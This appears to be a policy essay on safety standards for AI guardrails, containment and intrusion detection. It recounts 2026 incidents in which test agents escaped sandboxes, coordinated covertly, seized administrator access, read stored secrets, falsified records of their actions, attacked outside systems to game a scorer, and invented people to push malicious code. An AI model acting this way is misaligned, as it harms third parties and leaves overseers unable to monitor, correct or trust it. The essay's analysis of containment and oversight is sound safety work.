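# Engineering safety standards and compliance penalties for AI guardrails and containment

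## Guardrails, containment, intrusion detection and the kinds of safety standard

Some current proposals would treat the technical safeguards around AI systems, namely guardrails, containment and intrusion detection, as other industries treat safety equipment. An official body would specify what each safeguard must do, someone outside the company would check it, and a company that fell short would pay a penalty even if no accident had followed. Aviation, nuclear power and the electricity grid already work roughly like this.

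Most of the worry concerns AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using accounts. An agent can delete a file, for example, while a chatbot can only tell a person how to do it. The proposals would mainly bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer.

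### Guardrails

A guardrail is any technical measure that limits what an AI system says or does. It can be applied during the model's training, to its inputs and outputs, or to the actions it may take.

Guardrails start with training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred, which includes refusing dangerous requests. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee statistical. The training examples are a small sample of everything a user might type, so the model's average behaviour improves, but nobody can list the cases in which it will misbehave. This training also tends to make models refuse harmless requests.

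A filter is a separate program that reads what goes into the model or what comes out. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API block or flag text that falls into fixed categories, such as self-harm or hate speech. Developers can update a filter without changing the model. However, a filter catches only what its categories and labelled examples cover, and making it strict enough to stop more harmful text also makes it block more innocent text.

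Developers can also check an agent's actions after it chooses them and before it carries them out. The simplest check is a fixed permission, under which an agent can, for example, read a customer database but cannot delete from it. GuardAgent, a more elaborate research system that Ramnauth and colleagues describe, turns written safety rules into code that examines each planned action and rejects or alters the unsafe ones. These checks enforce rules more firmly than filters do, but someone has to specify the rules exactly and by hand, and the checks slow the agent down.

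*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that only limits on actions can keep agents safe. A model can learn to recognise harmful text, such as a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon. But when an agent moves money, the same command is harmless or harmful depending on whether the user authorised it, which the model cannot tell from the text. The paper therefore places the limit outside the model, through "least privilege", which gives the agent only the access its task needs. This is a good argument against relying on refusals alone, but a weaker one for giving up on training, since a model that respects a stated limit has to be stopped by the enforced one less often. In practice, developers combine layers of safeguards so that one failure does less damage, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

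Politicians also use "guardrail" to mean regulation itself, which causes confusion. A law that requires an output filter is a regulation, and the filter is the guardrail. Critics of the word include safety researchers at York. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, object to it as an image of regulation, because a highway guardrail presupposes a road whose course is already known.

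### Containment

Containment means keeping an AI system's effects inside a chosen boundary. It matters most when the guardrails have failed, because it limits how far a harmful action can spread. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where people can run or test a system without letting it reach anything outside. The idea is much older than today's AI. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition from 2000 that describes a tightly controlled environment where an untrusted program gets only essential permissions, usually with no access to files or the network.

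Isolation is one part of containment; the others are limited credentials, logging and shutdown. The fullest official account of them is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the institute wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. (It speaks of "super intelligence" throughout. That is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

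For isolation, the agencies recommend a strict allowlist of the only network addresses an agent may contact, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The machines should be single-use where possible. An agent should hold only the credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts) that its task requires. Controlling credentials matters as much as isolating the machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that cutting off one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Someone also has to revoke the agent's credentials.

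Logs let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary of the same guidance, they need time stamps, resistance to tampering, and enough detail to recover the agent's reasoning and tool use. The agent must have no way to alter them. A run that has gone wrong should be shut down automatically, similar agents should be paused, and nobody should restart anything before checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. These measures assume, as NIST, NSA and CISA state outright, that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

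Containment matters most during testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give government evaluators models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because the evaluators want to know the worst the model can do. The sandbox then also has to prevent the harm that the guardrails would normally prevent.

### Two meanings of intrusion detection

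Intrusion detection is monitoring that raises an alarm when a person or AI agent enters a system or acts in it without authorisation. The standard technical definition, in NIST's *intrusion detection system (IDS)*, includes real-time or near real-time warning of unauthorised attempts to access a system's resources. In AI policy, the term covers two different jobs.

The older job of intrusion detection is to protect the developer from outsiders, such as a thief who breaks in to copy a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). In the newer job, the intruder is the developer's own agent, and the victim may be a third party. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish the two by the system's role in the incident. A system is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the *source* of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that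 break the limits its operator set. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so the case is not a control incident.

The same event can be a break-in for one company and a loss of control for another. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

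Engineers usually separate security, which guards against adversaries, from safety, which guards against accidents and design flaws. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) draws the distinction in these terms. An escaping agent doesn't fit well in either category, because it is a fault in the developer's own system but behaves like an adversary.

Monitoring for control incidents also requires different equipment from ordinary intrusion detection. IEEE's *Intrusion Detection* notes that ordinary systems can look for threats that arise inside a protected network, but participants in NIST's workshop thought that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities might miss an agent's unauthorised actions. Developers therefore have to monitor the model's reasoning and outputs and the software that runs it, as well as the machine and the network. They also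 cannot rely on the affected organisations to notice an intrusion. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered real systems. Of the affected organisations that it managed to reach, two had detected nothing until Anthropic told them, SC Media reports. A law that required only "intrusion detection" would leave unclear whether developers had to run ordinary intrusion detection or monitor for control incidents.

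### Three ways to write a rule

Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, sorts safety rules along two lines. A rule can command an action or an outcome, and it can aim at one link in the chain that leads to an accident or at the accident as a whole. A prescriptive standard commands an action at one link: build this, do that. A performance standard sets a result at one link and leaves the means open. A management standard commands a process by which the firm itself must find and reduce its risks. (The remaining combination, an outcome for the problem as a whole, is the general duty to avoid harm, and liability belongs there.)

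Take a sandbox in which a developer tests how well a new model can hack. An invented prescriptive rule for it might read:

> The sandbox shall connect to other networks only through one monitored gateway, which shall refuse every address not on a written list. All credentials in the sandbox shall expire when the test ends.

An inspector would check the installation against the text by opening the gateway's settings, trying an address that is not on the list, and looking for a key that still works the next morning. Two inspectors should reach the same answer, and Coglianese counts ease of compliance and enforcement as the main attraction of such rules. Their weakness is that the same requirements do not suit every installation. A developer can meet all of them and still run an unsafe sandbox if the drafters did not anticipate the danger.

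A performance standard for the same sandbox could say:

> No action taken inside the sandbox shall affect a system outside it during 500 hours of trials by an independent team using a model at least as capable as any the developer will test in the sandbox.

Under a performance standard, the inspector pays little attention to how the sandbox works and focuses on who ran the trial, which model they used and whether they really tried to break the sandbox. Coglianese warns that firms may build to pass the test and that regulators may struggle to monitor results. The trial also carries a risk because it has a capable model try to break the sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems for such tests only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Coglianese also points out that if only one design achieves the required result, a performance standard gives a firm no more choice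 than a prescriptive one.

A management standard would run differently again:

> Before each series of tests, the developer shall assess how the model could affect outside systems, record its measures against each danger, and obtain a named executive's approval. The developer shall revise the assessment after every incident or near miss.

Here the inspector reads files, interviews staff and checks whether the firm followed its plan, but might never examine the sandbox itself. Some regulators also approve the plan beforehand, often in the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, find that this approach can work where firms differ greatly and results are hard to monitor, and Coglianese and Crum recommend it for AI for much the same reasons. However, it is hard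 to tell whether a long assessment is a good one, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is an ambiguous requirement.

In practice, regulators mix the three kinds of standard. In the pipeline and offshore oil regimes that Coglianese describes, every regulator used all of them, and there was little systematic evidence on which works better. The labels are also inconsistent, since some people call management rules "performance-based".

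### Who writes standards, and when they bind

Most bodies that write technical standards cannot punish anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. Industry experts do much of the drafting. NIST is a government agency, but its guidance is voluntary for private companies.

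A voluntary standard gains legal effect when a law or contract refers to it. For example, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that the European Union's Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as effective human oversight, and leaves the detail to standards. A company that follows the standards adopted by CEN and CENELEC receives a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the matching legal requirement. A company may use another method, but it must then show that it meets the requirement.

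In the United States, voluntary standards often become binding through government purchasing. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is nominally voluntary, but procurement rules require federal contractors to implement it, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes. Standards may also gain legal force through the courts. National Law Review predicts that the October guidance on AI agents will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

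Whatever gives a standard its force, someone has to show that a product or firm meets it. The testing, inspection or audit that shows this is called conformity assessment, and either the company or an outside body may carry it out. Some of the AI proposals would license independent verification organisations to test a developer's models and practices against a standard. NIST's AI centre already runs evaluations, more than 40 by May 2026 according to Edwards's report, but these explore what a model can do, not whether it meets a standard. A model can prove very dangerous in them even if its developer has broken no standard.

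### Penalty, liability and stop order

Suppose a law contains the prescriptive rule above, and an inspector finds that a key in a developer's sandbox kept working for three weeks after a test ended. The logs show that no agent used the key, and nobody has lost anything.

A compliance penalty is a sanction for breaking a rule, whether or not harm followed, so the regulator can fine the developer at once. Liability is a duty to pay for harm that has occurred, so the developer owes nothing here because nobody has been harmed. A stop order is a command to cease an activity. The regulator could forbid further tests in that sandbox until the developer had proved that the fault was fixed. The order would not be a punishment for past conduct, although the delay might cost the developer more than the fine.

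If an agent had used the key to enter a clinic's records, the fine and the stop order would still be available, and the clinic could also sue for its losses. If the developer had obeyed every rule and an agent had still done damage, there would be no breach to fine, but the developer might have to compensate the victim, depending on whether the law required fault. Coglianese sees general duties and liability as a possible backstop to other rules, with the drawback that their consequences come only after the event.

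The dispute over AI safeguards is largely about which of these tools should do the main work, and the participants hold four broad positions:

- Legislators should write requirements for containment and monitoring into law, and regulators should punish breaches whether or not anyone was hurt.
- Developers should write their own safety plans, and independent bodies should check both the plans and whether the developers keep to them.
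- Voluntary standards should come first, and binding rules should wait until engineers know which safeguards work.
- Developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, and the law should otherwise leave the choice of safeguards to them.

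## The AI escapes of 2026 and which safeguards were missing

The best-documented failure of AI containment so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 real software flaws, and an agent has to turn each one into a working attack. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with safeguards, and the other was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The controls that should have kept the agents off the internet failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

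### What OpenAI had left off

OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards that its customers' versions have. It had to leave out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have blocked the test. It also left out the standing instructions to stay within bounds and the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent takes them.

There is less reason to drop the instructions and the reviewer. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the rate at which the models attacked out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI checked. An evaluator may still leave both off, since a real attacker would, but containment and monitoring are then the only safeguards left.

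OpenAI's monitoring had a large gap. The company used automatic monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but it had concentrated on its employees' coding agents rather than research tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an earlier news account, reports that OpenAI disabled the monitoring for agents acting outside their sandbox, whereas the company's later, fuller report describes a gap in coverage. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably favourable, because the company improved those monitors after it knew what to look for.

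### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the faults it had found and put a rebuilt version online. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating, or why this mattered.

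OpenAI then noticed nothing for eleven days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems never alerted the researchers running the test.

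An alarm on 19 July finally started the investigation, but it concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders took more than five hours after the alarm to begin shutting the test down. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials, and publicly disclosed the cause on 21 July.

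### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), does not assess whether the safeguards worked, because the agreed scope excluded that question. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. Most of the evidence about missing safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI.

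METR shows that the containment failed to keep OpenAI's agents isolated from one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The group achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have, partly because some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the rest. A safety assessment of one agent in one sandbox would miss this danger.

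The investigators also found signs that agents had falsified records of their actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small and easy to spot. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. The difference matters for outside checks because an inspector who arrives after an incident depends on those records.

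The test was also faulty. It included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI had partly trained them to behave this way, since it had sometimes rewarded models that completed a training task by probing systems outside the task's limits.

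The attack could have done more damage if many of the agents had not stopped running by early on 12 July, before Hugging Face locked the rest out. The agents that stopped included all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not establish why they stopped.

### The UK institute's incident

Less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer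 refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also arranged for the developers' hacking filters to be off. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Neither organisation had a monitor built to watch the test as it ran. In both cases, general security monitoring raised the alarm. At AISI, it detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, so AISI was not especially quick to detect the problem. It did much better than OpenAI had in June at deciding how to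 respond to an alarm, although its 122 runs were far easier to stop and review than OpenAI's tens of thousands.

### Other cases

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing its past tests, and they had a simpler cause. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left the machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 systems before it was removed. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after a similar mistake, according to InfoCom's Greek news article *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

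The total number of incidents is uncertain. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of a security company also counts "over 80" incidents, but across four developers. Detection can also be slow. The same article reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

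### Neglected practice or a new problem?

Lawmakers can copy existing standards into a rule now if the companies neglected known security practice, but if agents can escape even when companies follow that practice, the rule would certify sandboxes that can't contain them.

*EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argues that long-standing but neglected practices, such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring, could have prevented the Hugging Face incident or made it less severe. It was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wants any new law to address demonstrated risks. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, similarly describes "a sandbox with a hole" in a system that apparently nobody was monitoring, in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*. California's lawsuit calls the attack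 "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Mogull spoke before the August reports, which mostly support his view. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential until July. The sandbox still had an indirect route to the internet, and on 19 July a machine beneath it had a publicly known fault. Mogull was wrong only about the monitoring, since a tool did raise an alarm in June, but staff let the test continue. Anthropic and Meta made even more basic mistakes.

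*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, says the incident "shattered the premise" that existing safety practices can contain frontier models. An article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, warns that models are increasingly able to break out of their containers. Some facts support this view. Even the software's maker did not know about several of the faults, so installing patches promptly would not have removed them. OpenAI responded to the July compromise much as a security manual would advise, but the agents got out again in about two days.

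Those two days are the best evidence for Branch's position, but they do not show that sandboxing itself has failed. OpenAI had repaired particular faults but kept the connection, and it removed the service from the test environment only after 20 July. In each of the cases above, the test environment had some route to the internet, by design or by mistake, so the events of 2026 do not show whether such agents could escape a fully disconnected sandbox. They do suggest that a connected sandbox will not contain models this capable for long, even after engineers fix every fault they know of.

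The two camps also agree more than they appear to. Branch calls the incident a foreseeable failure that followed from OpenAI's own choices, which EFF could accept. He mainly objects to leaving those choices to companies. In an open letter reported by InfoCom, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, blame both the models' behaviour and basic security failures. They ask developers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. This would make tests less realistic, since AISI opened the connection to match what a human attacker could do.

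### Which of the missing safeguards standards already name

General security standards, such as NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, already cover access limits, network boundaries, repairs and incident response. They were not written for testing an AI that reasons, cooperates with copies of itself and tries to cheat. The table sorts the main missing safeguards by whether general standards already cover them.

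| Safeguard | What went wrong in 2026 | Does an ordinary security standard name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, limited credentials | Many OpenAI test runs shared one credential | Yes |
| A closed network boundary | OpenAI's sandbox had an indirect route out; Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake | Yes |
| Prompt repair of known faults | An OpenAI machine had a publicly known fault | Yes |
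| Incident response | OpenAI let the test continue after the June alarm | Yes, but not when to stop an AI test |
| Isolation between agents | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages | Partly: it separates users, but does not address cooperation between copies of a model |
| Live monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions | OpenAI's monitors did not cover the test; AISI had none built for it | No |
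| Test tasks that an agent can solve honestly | Unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board | No |
| Training that does not reward breaking limits | OpenAI rewarded some out-of-bounds probing | No |

An inspector applying an existing standard could have found the credential and network problems before July. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA adds some of the missing safeguards. It recommends that operators define what each agent may do and have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. National Law Review describes the guidance as mapped throughout to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Organisations have so far announced their own measures for faulty tasks and training. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route,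 and OpenAI is setting thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves in training.

Incident response is the hardest of these to write into a standard. In June OpenAI had a monitoring tool, staff on call and an investigation that correctly identified the source of the alarm, so it might well have passed an audit of its procedures, but the staff then made the wrong decision. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most serious alarms from its chain-of-thought monitors. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside inspector could test that rule with a drill.

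## The case for writing containment requirements into law

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule voluntarily and could drop it. People who want containment written into law think such decisions should not rest with the company running the test, because other people are harmed when containment fails. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) lists Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system's website among the sites that AI agents breached. Neither victim had any say in how the developers ran their tests. AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, says in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of endorsements for the state's AI plan.

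EFF asks for a fairly narrow law. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues would apply it to any test or task that is highly likely to cause harm, whether the company running it developed the model or only uses it. Companies would have to isolate and monitor such work, and outsiders would investigate incidents. EFF wants the rules to rest on lasting security principles so that lawmakers wouldn't have to rewrite them for every new model.

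The July attack is a good argument for giving outside investigators legal powers. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the safeguards, but an investigator who did not need the company's permission could have assessed them.

### California's blueprint

California's plan goes much further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers build a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. A milder law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but only those that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. An agent can therefore break into a company without the developer having to report it. In September 2026, after the escapes, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend something stronger, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop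 new AI safety plans* (2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November. It recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for training and development as well as for released models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Covering development matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. CalMatters reports that the new standards would refer to national and international ones, so the state would not have to write everything from scratch.

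A developer would also have to prove it can shut its models down. This takes more than one switch, because a frontier model may run on many machines owned by other companies. Al Bayan's Arabic news article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes protocols, agreed with cloud providers, for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would periodically try out these protocols to make sure a model cannot resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The article concedes that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to stop.

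The developer would still have the first duty to contain a fault. If it could not or would not act, the state could order the model stopped. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey until a judge granted one. Afterwards, the emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

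A mistaken order could therefore cut off a developer's customers before a judge had reviewed it. Waiting for a court hearing would be worse in a real emergency, because the order would probably come too late. The high threshold also limits the damage officials could do. State law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell well short of that, although officials might have argued that OpenAI was losing control of its agents. The baseline standards would matter more than the stop order for escapes like July's.

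The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent. None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January.

### The federal kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that deals mainly with AI shutdown, on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

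The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would apply to companies offering others access to a model that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

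A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The department could then order the company to take measures proportionate to the danger, up to a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself. Officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

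The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company would pay nothing for a trivial violation or technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovery.

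Supporters argue that the government is already shutting models down without a proper procedure. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu notes in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to use an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking skills. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, adds the commercial argument that customers will give agents riskier work if developers can stop those agents, just as cars can go fast because they have brakes.

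Lieu's office also presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would probably not have applied to it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. A lawyer could argue that agents that have left the test environment are no longer being tested, but the text is unclear on this. Timing may explain the mismatch, since the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. That date also weakens a complaint in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

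In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the better objection that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against an intrusion. The July dates support him, because OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. A 15-day reporting deadline would have given OpenAI until 4 August, and even California's 48 hours would have given it until 22 July. An emergency order can end a danger that lasts for weeks, but it can hardly stop a break-in that is over in two days.

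The duty to keep a working shutdown is the more useful half of the bill because it applies even without an order. But OpenAI already had the means to stop its test in June. Its staff did not realise that they should, and the bill would not require anyone to monitor a test.

Other federal proposals mostly leave the same gap. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That review would come too late to contain a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds came closer to addressing this in October, when they urged the administration to set mandatory standards and to test models for their ability to evade sandboxes,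 according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

Congress could also block part of California's plan. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. One sponsor has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but had not published the new text by late November.

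### Scaling controls to an agent's permissions

The kill switch bill covers models according to the cost of the computing behind them, a rough proxy for intelligence. A law could instead scale the controls to what an agent has permission to do. An agent that can only read public web pages would need few controls, however intelligent it was. One that can move money or change a hospital's records would need a monitor, a tested shutdown and perhaps a person's approval for each major action, even if it ran on a small, cheap model.

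Basing containment rules on an agent's permissions would extend the principle of least privilege into law. An inspector can read those permissions from the agent's account settings, whereas there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. A permission threshold also stays the same as models improve. A threshold of $100 million of computing would shift as computing gets cheaper, which is presumably why the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year. Permission-based rules would also cover the companies that deploy agents, as EFF's proposal does.

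The main weakness of basing rules on an agent's permissions became clear in July, when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service despite having narrow permissions on paper. The more capable an agent is, the less reliable its official permissions are as a guide to what it can reach. A company could also split a risky job among several agents with modest permissions, and the agents could combine the parts by exchanging messages. Permissions are therefore a sensible basis for rules on everyday use, where an agent mostly stays within its limits, but rules for tests of hacking ability must also account for the model's capabilities.

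### Drafting one rule in full

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praises California's recommendations on incident reporting but warns that much depends on the details of the legislative text. The same is true of containment. Most people in this camp would accept the rule that dangerous tests must run in an isolated, monitored environment. No inspector could enforce it as it stands, because a developer could dispute what "dangerous", "isolated" and "monitored" mean. A fuller version might read like this (the wording and all the figures are invented):

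> (a) This rule applies when a developer runs an AI agent that can execute code and either sets it a hacking task or has removed a safeguard that the public version has. (b) The developer shall list every machine in the test beforehand. Listed machines shall have no direct or indirect connection to any other machine, except links that carry records out and stop commands in. Agents in separate runs shall not be able to exchange data. (c) The developer shall give agents only credentials made for that run. These shall give access only to the listed machines and shall expire when the run ends. (d) The developer shall record each agent's commands, network traffic and reasoning where no agent can alter the record, and keep the record for two years. (e) If an agent contacts or tries to contact an unlisted machine, an alarm shall reach a named person within five minutes of the attempt. That person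 shall stop every run within 30 minutes of the alarm, unless they have shown that no agent made the attempt. (f) Before the first run, an outside team shall have tried for 100 hours to break out and failed, and the developer shall have shut down a full-sized rehearsal within 30 minutes. The developer shall arrange both again after any change to the listed machines and before testing a more capable model. (g) The regulator may permit a named outside connection for a single test if a person watches it throughout.

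The trigger in (a) relies on facts that an inspector can check. EFF would start from a high likelihood of harm, which would leave the first estimate to whoever runs the test, and AISI's estimate was out of date. The clause covers any run because a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by calling the work training. But a developer could still avoid it by selling an unguarded version to the public, since the run would then lack no safeguard that the public version has. The trigger will also become outdated because it names hacking, the danger of 2026. It would not cover an agent that does damage during a job other than hacking with all its safeguards on.

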